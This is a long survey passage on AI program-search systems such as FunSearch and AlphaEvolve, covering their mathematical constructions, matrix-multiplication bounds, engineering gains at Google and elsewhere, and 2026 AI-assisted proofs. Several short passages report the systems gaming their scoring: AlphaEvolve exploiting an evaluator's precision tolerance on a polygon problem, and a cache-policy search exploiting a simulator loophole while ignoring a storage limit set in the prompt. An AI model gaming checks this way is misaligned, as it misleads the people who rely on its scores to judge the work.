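FunSearch's best-known results concern cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, from a grid with coordinates 0, 1 and 2, in which no three points are in a line. Lines wrap around the edges of the grid, so three points are in a line when, in each coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set in two dimensions because they never use the value 2, so no three of them can have all different values in any coordinate. Using only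 0s and 1s gives a cap set of 2^*n* points in *n* dimensions, or 256 in eight.

Mathematicians get larger cap sets by combining smaller ones. Pairing every point of a cap set in two dimensions with every point of one in six gives a cap set in eight. The largest in two dimensions has 4 points and the largest in six has 112, so the combined set has 448. A more complicated combination had reached 496, and nobody knew the maximum in any dimension above six. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, without a built-in method for combining smaller ones.

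According to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, only 4 of 140 runs found a 512-point cap set. Each successful run produced a program as well as a list of points. When the researchers read the program, they noticed that it gave a point a different priority when the same value appeared at mirrored positions, such as the second and the second to last. They used this pattern to work out a short description of the set by hand, and found that it resembled the 112-point cap set in six dimensions.

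FunSearch also raised the lower bound on γ, the growth rate of the largest cap sets. A cap set of *c* points in *n* dimensions proves that γ is at least the *n*th root of *c*. The 512-point set gives only 2.181, well below the 2.2180 that mathematicians already had. Their bound came from "admissible sets," which are recipes for combining many small cap sets into one in a very high dimension. FunSearch first improved the bound with an admissible set of 792 vectors of length 12. This problem was much easier for FunSearch, since every run beat the old bound.

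FunSearch reached vectors of length 24 by searching only among recipes with Ellenberg's symmetry. A recipe with 237,984 of these vectors gave the final lower bound on γ of 2.2202. In 1,000 dimensions, that guarantees a cap set about 2.7 times as large as the old bound did. The upper limit on γ has not changed, and finding larger cap sets cannot lower it.

### Evolving a search instead of an answer

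FunSearch's programs build their answer directly, which works well when the answer has a pattern. The 237,984 vectors take about 5.7 million digits to write out, far too many for a model to propose or edit, but the program that generates them is a few lines long. Searching among short programs therefore favors regular objects, and many of the best ones in this part of mathematics are regular.

In other problems, such as packing shapes into a container, the best solution may follow no rule, so a program that builds it directly would have to list every position. For many such problems, AlphaEvolve instead evolves a program that searches for a solution. The outer loop gives each candidate program the best solution found so far and a time limit, for example 1,000 seconds. The program tries to improve the solution, and the evaluator scores the result.

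One advantage is that a single model call now leads to 1,000 seconds of ordinary computing, in which the program may test a huge number of objects. Another is that the search can change its methods as it goes. Novikov and colleagues found that early programs were good at making large gains from a random start, while later ones were better at fine-tuning an object already near the record. A person could write such a sequence of programs, but would have to guess in advance when each method would stop working. The drawback is that the last program may only be able to refine one particular object, and it explains much less than FunSearch's cap set program did.

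Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, starting each time from a simple or random object. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some of the matched results are probably the best possible. The problems were not a random sample. Two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the ones that led to discoveries and advised on how to present them to AlphaEvolve.

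The improvements vary a great deal in size:

| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | Better is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | higher |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | 0.380926 | 0.380924 | lower |
| Edge of a hexagon that holds a set of smaller ones | 4.000 | 3.942 | lower |
| Exponent in a problem on sums and differences | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | higher |
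| Total radius of circles packed in a square | 2.6340 | 2.6358 | higher |

The first row is the kissing number problem, which is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch another sphere of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 6 for circles in the plane, 12 for balls in ordinary space, and unknown in 11 dimensions. Other loops soon overtook the circle packing record at little cost, so that record is weaker evidence of the problem's difficulty than it might seem from the table.

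### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers, with 48 multiplications. It works for matrices of complex numbers. The school method uses 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 grid of blocks and applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49.

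Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be applied to its own parts. A 16×16 matrix is a 4×4 grid of 4×4 blocks, so multiplying two of them takes 48 block products, each of which takes 48 ordinary ones. For a matrix with *n* = 4^*k* rows, the total is

48^k = n^(log₄ 48) ≈ n^2.792.

With 49 multiplications, the exponent is log₄ 49, or about 2.807. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, which take five levels of recursion, the new method needs 254.8 million multiplications, about 10% fewer than the 282.5 million Strassen's method needs.

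The 48 products came from an optimizer whose code the language model rewrote. Finding this kind of matrix multiplication method amounts to writing a certain three-dimensional table of numbers as a sum of simple terms, with one multiplication per term. The seed program was a standard optimizer that starts from random numbers and adjusts them step by step until the terms add up to the table. AlphaEvolve added random noise to help the search escape poor solutions, a penalty that pushed the numbers toward whole and half values, and limits that tightened and loosened in cycles.

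The evaluator ran each optimizer from many random starts, rounded the numbers to make the result exact, and recorded the smallest number of terms and how many starts reached it. The count of starts gave the loop something to improve during the long stretches when the number of terms did not fall.

The same approach improved the record for 14 matrix sizes. The largest gains were three multiplications each, from 66 to 63 for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix and from 93 to 90 for a 4×5 matrix by a 5×6 matrix. For some sizes, the optimizers did better when the researchers included their own ideas in the seed program, though the 4×4 result came from a simple seed.

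#### What others added to the result

Novikov and colleagues call 48 the first improvement on Strassen in 56 years for this setting, and the last three words are important. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed. One uses an identity that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968:

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

Each entry of a 4×4 product is a sum of four terms, so it needs two products of the bracketed kind, or 32 for all 16 entries. The corrections x₁x₂ depend only on the row and the corrections y₁y₂ only on the column, so each set adds 8 multiplications. The total is also 48. But the identity assumes that x₂y₂ equals y₂x₂, which is generally false when the entries are blocks of numbers, so Winograd's method cannot be applied recursively. AlphaEvolve's method can, and its gain in the exponent comes from that recursion.

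Another limit was the method's use of complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so on a matrix of ordinary numbers the method could need up to three times as many multiplications as its count suggests. Its lower exponent would make up for this only after 54 levels of recursion, for matrices with more than 10^32 rows. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic removed the problem in a 2025 paper that transforms AlphaEvolve's method into an equivalent one with 48 multiplications and no complex numbers. This was possible because AlphaEvolve had produced an exact method that anyone could inspect and alter.

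The result did not affect the record for very large matrices. Mathematicians had long known methods with exponents far below 2.792, although these are faster only for matrices too large for any computer to ever handle.

### The study of 67 problems

In January 2025 Tao and Gómez-Serrano began working with two Google DeepMind mathematicians, Adam Wagner and Bogdan Georgiev. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the four tried AlphaEvolve on a new problem every day or two for a few months and learned to write better prompts. Their paper, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), covers 67 problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several.

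The speed of setting up a problem may matter more than the individual records. A mathematician exploring a problem by computer usually writes a specialized program, which can take weeks. With AlphaEvolve, the main work was writing an evaluator and a prompt. The four researchers therefore had time to try problems where they expected to find nothing.

They also ran AlphaEvolve in what they called generalizer mode. The evaluator scores a program on many sizes of the same problem, so the loop favors programs that express a general rule over those that handle only one size. In the finite field Kakeya problem, for example, the aim is to find a small set of grid points that contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve proposed a rule for building such sets in three dimensions. Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning model, then proved that the rule always works, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned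 the proof into a form that a computer could check.

AlphaEvolve was also very good at finding mistakes in the evaluators. Tao has described a problem about polygons in which every corner must have four other corners at equal distances from it. The first evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve got a high score for a useless answer by putting many of the corners in almost the same place, so that the evaluator counted their distances as equal. This is the kind of exploit that Ought expected from systems selected by outcomes. Experts could see the trick by looking at the polygon, and they tightened the evaluator. A flaw in a simulator or a training benchmark could be much harder to notice.

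*ImprovEvolve* (2026) asks the model to evolve a program with three parts, which create a starting solution, improve a given solution, and disturb a solution by a chosen amount. Fixed code written by a person then alternates between disturbing and improving, with a schedule for how strong each disturbance should be. This set new records for packing 11, 12, 15 and 16 hexagons into a larger one, a problem on which AlphaEvolve had held the record. The gain is evidence that good fixed code can organize some of the search in place of the model. It also supports Davis's view, since a person had to think of the arrangement, and people edited some of the evolved programs by hand to get further records.

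### What a construction leaves open

All of these results are constructions, which can settle at most one side of a question. An arrangement of 593 spheres proves that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 593, but it gives no reason to think that 594 is impossible.

A small case shows how the two sides differ. A Zarankiewicz number is the largest number of links that can join two groups of points without creating a forbidden pattern. Suppose each group has three points and the forbidden pattern is two points on the left that both link to the same two points on the right. Six links are possible without creating this pattern. If the points on the right are A, B and C, the first point on the left can link to A and B, the second to B and C, and the third to C and A. Anyone can check this arrangement in seconds, and a search would find it almost at once.

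Seven links can be proved impossible by counting pairs of points on the right. A point on the left with two links uses one pair, and a point with three links uses all three. There are only three pairs, and no two points on the left may use the same one. Seven links would use at least five pairs, for example when the three points on the left have three, two and two links. This argument covers every arrangement of seven links at once, whereas a failed search proves nothing unless it tries them all. A computer could do that in a case this small, but it quickly becomes impossible as the groups grow.

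The evolved programs in the 2026 paper on Zarankiewicz numbers look for such arrangements, so they find lower bounds. A lower bound is the exact answer only when it equals an upper bound proved by other means.

The best known method for multiplying 3×3 matrices uses 23 multiplications. AlphaEvolve matched that number but did not improve on it, though a better method might still exist. *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers* (2026) proves that methods with whole-number coefficients need at least 22, up from the previous bound of 21, so their minimum is either 22 or 23. The proof works through 496 versions of the problem, nearly all with extra conditions on the matrices, and finds the exact answer for 359 of them. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the check takes 11 hours on one processor core.

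A search can also refute a conjecture by finding a counterexample, but it cannot confirm one. The 67 problems included Crouzeix's conjecture, an inequality about matrices. A single matrix that violated it would have been a major discovery. AlphaEvolve found none, which would be expected if the conjecture were true or if counterexamples were merely rare. A manuscript on the conjecture's "complete" form has since appeared in OpenAI's release of October 2026, a very different kind of AI result.

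The FunSearch team said in 2023 that proving theorems was outside their method's scope because an evolutionary search needs a score that rises as candidates improve. A proof attempt either works or does not, and it is still unclear how to score a partial proof fairly.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The search for the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, shows both what a loop can contribute and what its limits are. The exponent is the lowest power of *n* that the work of multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices can approach as *n* grows. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

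For about 40 years, every improvement to the upper bound on ω came from refining one technique, the "laser method." Its modern version turns the problem into an optimization. A theorem by Josh Alman and colleagues guarantees that any set of parameters that meets certain constraints proves an upper bound on ω, so a computer can search for parameters that give a lower one.

Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, reduced the upper bound on the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. They first reorganized the computation by hand to run efficiently on graphics chips, which let them use a more detailed version of the problem, with about 7 million parameters instead of 25,000. They also designed a new optimizer using techniques from machine learning. These steps alone lowered the bound by about 0.000097.

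AlphaEvolve then modified the optimizer. Each candidate took about five hours to test on one GPU and started from the best parameters its parent had found. The total reduction grew to about 0.000162, with roughly 40% from AlphaEvolve and the rest from the human-designed steps. The team recomputed everything in exact arithmetic to rule out rounding errors. The improvement is small, but similar in size to most others of the past 40 years. Dupont and colleagues expected a much larger one to need new mathematical ideas.

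Within weeks, a different kind of AI system produced new ideas. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that an internal OpenAI model brought the bound below 2.258 in late September, and that OpenAI released its proof of 9/4, or 2.25, on October 2. The proof starts from polynomial multiplication instead of using the laser method. The new bound is about 0.121 below AlphaEvolve's, a drop some 750 times as large as the one Dupont and colleagues had achieved.

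| Method | Bound on ω | Doubling *n* multiplies the work by |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 7 |
| AlphaEvolve's 4×4 method, 2025 | 2.792 | 6.93 |
| Laser method before AlphaEvolve | 2.371339 | 5.17 |
| Laser method with AlphaEvolve, August 2026 | 2.371177 | 5.17 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.76 |

AlphaEvolve could not have made this jump in the search that Dupont and colleagues set up, because its evaluator only scored parameters for the laser method. A loop with a different evaluator might conceivably have found a better starting identity for some other method. But someone would first have had to guess that they should search among polynomials, and to prove that a good polynomial identity leads to a bound on ω.

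OpenAI's proof shows that fast methods must exist without describing one, whereas a search produces an explicit method. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, found this preference for "existence instead of construction" in several of OpenAI's proofs. People soon found an explicit algorithm, given in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), that uses only whole-number arithmetic and reaches the same exponent. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extends the proof to every number system of the relevant kind and shows that the technique cannot reach an exponent below 9/4.

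That left the possibility that some other technique could. On November 24 OpenAI published a proof that none can, so ω is exactly 9/4. It is a proof by contradiction: if a faster method existed, it could be used to shrink a certain type of computing network repeatedly, until the network was smaller than a separately proved minimum. Lean has checked the value of the exponent.

The theorem gives only a weak lower bound for small matrices. Its general formula requires at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is only 12 for 4×4 matrices. It is still unknown whether 48 can be beaten, and the answer may come from a search or from a proof like the one for 3×3 matrices.

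### How the AI systems behind the new theorems worked

The bounds on ω are part of a collection that OpenAI began publishing on October 6, 2026. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal frontier model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the first release had 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, and that the model had received about 4,000 problems. That is roughly one group for every eleven problems. This rate is not comparable to AlphaEvolve's success rate of one in five, because AlphaEvolve's problems were chosen to suit a search.

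OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The selected results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each, according to repository figures reported in Chinese by 凤凰网 in *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026). The agent had no seed program and no numerical score to improve, so it had to judge for itself whether a half-finished argument was worth continuing. The FunSearch team did not know how to write that judgment into an evaluator.

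This puts much more of the chain of reasoning inside the model than AlphaEvolve does. Three hours is still short next to a research project of several months, and the figure doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model. But the most important theorems of 2026 came from systems that reason at length, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that frozen models making brief proposals are the best route to new mathematics.

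Results from this approach are checked less thoroughly than those from a search loop, where every stored candidate has passed the evaluator. By late November, Lean proofs covered about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's collection. In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts that had no Lean proofs, after a sign error was found.

Reasoning models have also found remarkable constructions, so the work does not divide neatly into constructions from the loops and proofs from the reasoning models. For example, Paul Erdős's unit distance problem asks how to place *n* points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best. OpenAI announced that one of its general-purpose reasoning models had disproved this with an infinite family of better arrangements.

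A search loop would have had trouble here, even though arrangements of points are easy to score. The conjecture is about growth as *n* increases without limit, so a better arrangement of 100 or 10,000 points would not refute it. The loop would need to find a rule that works for every size, and something else would need to prove that the rule's advantage keeps growing. Generalizer mode followed by a reasoning model, as in the Kakeya example, might do both.

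Xie's survey lists other counterexamples in OpenAI's collection. One is to Borsuk's conjecture, which says that any bounded shape in *d* dimensions can be cut into *d* + 1 pieces of smaller diameter. As of 2014, the lowest dimension with a known counterexample was 64, and OpenAI's model found one in dimension 9.

Neither kind of system has yet produced a new theory. Xie examined 38 of the 372 groups, chosen because their problems are prominent, and found many ideas that could be useful elsewhere, including new lemmas and ways of organizing a proof. Xie used one lemma to extend a result about the size of simple logic circuits from depth three to every fixed depth. But nothing in the sample compared in scope with the great theoretical frameworks of modern mathematics. Search loops have produced even fewer reusable ideas, although Ellenberg's symmetry shows that a short program can give a mathematician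 a new idea.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous theorem of the year, the Riemann hypothesis, came from a third way of working. The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model, Claude. By his account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction of the work. He started with an easier setting, then moved to another that seemed to let him combine two ideas. Near the end, Claude made a crucial suggestion. The long-range direction came at least partly from a person, as it did when Ellenberg redirected FunSearch.

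The result is very different from a FunSearch program. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more than people have ever written in the language. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

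AI proofs don't have to be this opaque. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) explains how human experts have made sense of an earlier one, which established a weaker statement about the same function. But a proof can be correct without being short, whereas FunSearch's outer loop favors short programs, which probably made the symmetry Ellenberg found easier to see.

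## What the loops have improved in scheduling, kernels and chips

A search loop can find a better mathematical object but cannot prove it is the best. Engineers rarely need such a proof. If a program runs millions of times a day, a version that is 1% faster is worth using, and a better one can replace it later. Engineers can also deploy the evolved code and measure what it saves, which checks the score that guided the search.

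### Scheduling jobs in Google's data centers

Google's cluster manager, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines as the jobs arrive. Each job needs processors (CPUs) and memory. A machine that runs out of either one can't take more jobs, and engineers call what it has left of the other "stranded" capacity. Assigning the jobs is a version of online bin packing in which every item has two sizes.

AlphaEvolve evolved the function that scores machines for each waiting job. Borg works out which machines have room and can run the job, and the function only affects how it ranks them. A poor function could waste capacity, but it could not send a job to an unsuitable machine. Novikov and colleagues started the search from the function Google was already using. They evaluated candidates in a simulator of Google's data centers, using snapshots of past workloads and capacity.

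The evolved function needs only two numbers. Let *c* be the CPUs the job needs divided by the CPUs the machine has free, and let *m* be the same fraction for memory. Then

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory, and three machines have room for it.

| Machine | Free CPUs | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
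| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| B | 4 | 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.25 | −3.25 |
| C | 16 | 64 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | −2.25 |

The job goes to machine C. The sum c + m is small when the job would take up little of the free capacity, so the rule favors machines with more free capacity, the opposite of Best Fit. The sum m/c + c/m equals 2 when the job uses the same fraction of both resources and grows as the two fractions move apart, which is why B scores below A despite having more free memory. Two such jobs would fill A exactly, but on B they would use all the CPUs and leave 16 GB of memory stranded. For a job that needs 2 CPUs and 16 GB, the order reverses, and A scores −4 and B scores −3.

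The team tested the function on recent workloads not used in the search, then deployed it across Google's whole fleet. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator. On average, the function recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources. Few other results from search loops have been confirmed by measurements after deployment, although only Google can check the number.

The alternative was to train a neural network with deep reinforcement learning to make the scheduling decisions. The team preferred AlphaEvolve because its code performed better, and because engineers could read it, debug it, predict its behavior and deploy it easily. This is only weak evidence against long-horizon training for research, because the network would have learned to place jobs, and people would still have had to design and test it.

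### Kernels

A kernel here is a small program that performs one operation on an accelerator chip. One kernel that Google uses to train Gemini multiplies large matrices by splitting them into tiles and processing the tiles in turn. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and the operations that run before and after. Engineers had either tuned the size for each shape or written rules by hand, which took months.

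AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks the tile size, scoring each candidate by the kernel's actual running time on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, searched on half of them and kept the other half for testing. Tiling changes only how the chip divides up the arithmetic, so a bad rule slows the kernel without making its answers wrong. The new rule sped up the kernel by an average of 23% and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

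These two figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23, or about 81%, of its former time, which saves about 19%. If that saving is 1% of total training time, the kernel's share was 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%. (If "23%" means that the running time fell by 23%, the share was about 4.3%.) Even a kernel that took no time would therefore have shortened training by only about 5%. The 1% saving is still valuable because training a large model uses so much computing.

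#### Editing the compiler's output

AlphaEvolve also worked on attention, the core computation in most modern language models. The XLA compiler translates Google's attention code into a series of lower-level versions, and AlphaEvolve edited these directly for an important model that Google runs at scale on GPUs. This was harder than choosing tile sizes because the compiler had already optimized the code and the code was in a format meant for debugging.

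An edit at this level can change the code's output as well as its speed. The evaluator therefore compared every candidate's output with the original's on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The attention kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs 15% faster. Novikov and colleagues do not report what this saved in production.

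#### Encryption

Correctness is even more important in cryptography, where a small mistake can expose private data. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but this takes hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times as much computation as working on unencrypted data. Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, tried to speed up the encrypted computation by running AlphaEvolve on 100 TPU chips for a day, using running time measured on the chips as the score.

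In one encryption scheme, the time for a central operation called bootstrapping fell from 10 milliseconds to 4. The gain came from three changes to the implementation:

- Unrolling a loop, so that several steps could share data already in the chip's memory, cut the time from 10 milliseconds to 7.8.
- Splitting a large array in two, so that the chip could load data while it computed, cut it to 6.3.
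- Removing a conversion between number formats nearly halved what was left. The input values ran only from 0 to 255, and the existing format could already hold them.

In a second scheme, two operations became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. The starting point in each case was a library written by experts, which is a strong baseline.

The tests for the first scheme encrypted random inputs, ran the new code on them, decrypted the results and compared them with the right answers. The evaluator also required at least 128 bits of security, a common standard. Random-input tests can miss a rare error, and Gorantala and colleagues consider automatically checking that two versions of such code always behave alike to be an unsolved problem. A programmer therefore reviews the best version before it enters the library.

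### Rules inside a compiler

*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) applied AlphaEvolve to LLVM, a widely used compiler. One decision a compiler makes is whether to "inline" a function, replacing a call to it with a copy of its code. Inlining usually makes a program longer, but if only one place calls the function, the compiler can delete the original after copying it, and the program gets shorter.

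AlphaEvolve evolved the code that decides whether LLVM inlines each function call. LLVM first checks whether inlining is legal, so no decision can produce an incorrect program. The search started from code that never inlined, and it scored candidates by the size of the compiled program. After a day and a half, the evolved code made a large program used in Google's search service 5.23% smaller than LLVM's own rules did.

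The search worked better when the model left the numerical thresholds blank and an ordinary tuning program filled them in. The share of invalid candidates fell from over 65%, when the model wrote everything, to 13%. The search then reached a reduction of more than 5% in about five hours.

Across more than ten of Google's programs, the best evolved rules reduced size by an average of 8.79%, only about 0.3 percentage points more than the 8.52% from a neural network that Google already used for this decision. The clearer advantage is that the evolved rules are 143 lines of ordinary code. LLVM's handwritten rules take 2,115 lines, although they serve more purposes than saving space.

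Making programs faster was much harder than making them smaller. Running times are noisy, and measuring one requires rebuilding the compiler and running a large program. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the proposer, the search stalled when its programs were still 2.4% slower than those built with LLVM's rules. With the stronger Gemini 3 Pro and the same seed, it still had not beaten LLVM's rules after 100 rounds, which took about a week. The researchers then started a new Gemini 3 Pro run from the best program in the stalled search, and it finished 0.61% ahead of LLVM's rules. The outer loop could not have made this change, because it involved starting a new search from an old one's results.

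### Circuits and caches

Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the code, written in the hardware language Verilog, for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, to reduce the circuit's area and power use. Engineers had already optimized the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found an edit that removed some unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. The software that later turns Verilog into a detailed circuit found the same improvement independently, so the finished chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve. Seeing such a change early still helps designers.

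More ambitious work on processors has so far stayed in simulation. In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write replacement policies for a processor's cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A replacement policy decides what to remove when the cache is full. A simulator called ChampSim scored each policy by how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle. On recordings of Google workloads, the search took two days to find a policy 5.3% better than the previous best. On a standard set of benchmark programs that researchers had already studied heavily, a 0.9% gain took 18 days.

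The two-day figure is the time needed to improve on years of other people's research. Gupta and colleagues tried simple seeds, but the simulations were so slow that they switched to the source code of Mockingjay, the previous best policy.

Simulation also created two problems for the search:

- A full simulation of one processor core can take more than 12 hours, and some simulations of several cores take two to four days. The team searched on shorter runs and tested the finalists on longer ones, where some of the gains did not carry over.
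- A simulator accepts designs that no one could build. The prompt limited each policy to 48 KB of storage, but the models occasionally ignored it, and the search also exploited a loophole in the simulator. People had to check by hand that the final policies were realistic.

#### A prefetching competition

*ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) made the storage limit part of the evaluator. The task was prefetching, or loading data into the cache before a program needs it. The rules came from a 2026 competition that set a separate storage limit for each of the cache's three levels. Every candidate had to include a function that reported the design's storage use, and the evaluator rejected any design over the limit. The model wrote these functions too, so the check depended on their accuracy. Gonzalez and colleagues used other language models to look for errors and checked the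 final design by hand.

Evolving all three levels together made little progress, since a change that helped one level could cancel a gain at another. The researchers therefore had the loop evolve the level closest to the processor first, then freeze it and move on to the next, and later work on all three together. In under two months, it tried more than 12,000 designs.

The result beat the competition's human-designed winning entry by 0.3% on an evaluation set that included workloads the search had not seen. It did best with a single core and limited memory bandwidth, where it was 4.6% faster than the competition's baseline, compared with 2.6% for the human-designed winner. It gained little with several cores, because those simulations were too slow to use until the last stage of the search. A loop of short proposals could thus carry out a two-month project, but people decided how to divide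 it into stages.

### Systems research outside Google

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the method on 11 published problems in computer systems, mainly using OpenEvolve. Each search took at most 12 hours and cost no more than $20. The searches found some improvement on the comparison program in nine tasks. In one task they only matched the best published method, and in another, compressing a neural network, they produced a model of similar size with 14.2% worse predictions.

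One of the best results is in scheduling for language models built from many smaller networks called experts, some of which are much busier than others. A scheduling program spreads the experts over several GPUs to give each GPU a similar amount of work. The original program took about 540 milliseconds to assign the experts one at a time, each to the least busy GPU.

The evolved program sorts the experts by workload and deals them out to the GPUs in a snake pattern, left to right and then right to left. Suppose three GPUs share six experts with workloads of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The first pass deals out 6, 5 and 4, and the return pass gives 3 to the last GPU, 2 to the middle one and 1 to the first. Every GPU then has a workload of 7. If both passes had gone left to right, the totals would have been 9, 7 and 5. The pattern needs no comparisons between GPUs, so it can run as a few fast array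 operations. The program took 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the work just as well.

An AI company had already found the same trick. Its unpublished program took 19.6 milliseconds, so the evolved program was about five times as fast. Cheng and colleagues think it very unlikely that the models were trained on the company's code.

In another task, the loop improved a policy for running jobs on discounted cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. When a job is behind schedule, the published policy uses a discounted machine whenever one is available and can lose a lot of time switching. The evolved policy tracks how long recent machines lasted and waits if they seem unreliable and there is time to spare. It saved 7% more on average while meeting every deadline.

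#### Averages instead of best runs

Different students had run these studies with different settings, and most reported results were the best a search found. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore ran a more systematic comparison in *Let the Barbarians In*, covering ten tasks, three search systems and two proposers, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They ran each combination three times, with 100 rounds per run, which gives six averages per task to compare with the human-designed method.

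| Task | Better is | Human design | Range of the six averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing network measurements | higher | 0.822 | 0.850–0.954 |
| Placing AI models on GPUs | higher | 21.9 | 26.2–26.3 |
| Reordering tables for a language model | higher | 0.692 | 0.710–0.729 |
| Ordering database transactions | higher | 2,725 | 3,616–4,239 |
| Discounted machines, several regions | lower | 92.3 | 79.5–81.5 |
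| Controlling network congestion | higher | 69.0 | 69.0–115.2 |
| Balancing experts across GPUs | higher | 0.127 | 0.118–0.134 |
| Discounted machines, one region | lower | 101.7 | 95.7–112.7 |
| Copying data between clouds | lower | 626 | 690–955 |
| Coordinating several AI agents | higher | 0.380 | 0.188–0.333 |

On five tasks, all six averages beat the human design. Two of those were weaker tests, because nobody had published a method for several regions or for the version of transaction ordering in which the loop did best. On the last two tasks in the table, none of the averages reached the human result, although the paper's summary lists a 7% improvement on coordinating agents. With one region, only one of the three search systems beat the published policy on average. The best run for balancing experts was 13 times as fast as the company's program, but the averages for that task were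 close to the human score, so a typical run is much less impressive than the best one.

### Figures that only the companies can check

Novikov and colleagues describe how they tested their 2025 results, but many later figures come with no description of testing. The product announcement *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) repeats the 0.7%, 23% and 1% figures without adding measurements.

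In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had reduced the amount of data that Spanner, Google's distributed database, writes to storage per request by 20%. Spanner stores new data in batches and later merges them, so it writes the same data more than once. AlphaEvolve improved the rules for merging. The report does not explain how the team measured the reduction or how much of Spanner uses the new rules.

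The May report also mentions cache policies that took two days instead of months and compiler work that made software nearly 9% smaller. These are probably the results of Gupta and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues. If so, the cache result is a gain in a simulator, and the compiler result is very close to what Google's neural network had already achieved. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, says in the report that AlphaEvolve proposed a "counterintuitive" circuit that is now part of the next TPU, but there are no figures for the area or power it saves.

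Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers on July 9, 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, list gains that customers have reported:

- Klarna, a payments company, tried nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks and doubled the speed of one of its largest training systems.
- FM Logistic, which runs warehouses, improved its routes by 10.4% and saved more than 15,000 kilometers of staff travel.
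- Coolblue, an online retailer, cut the error of its demand forecasts by over 5% in 200 rounds.

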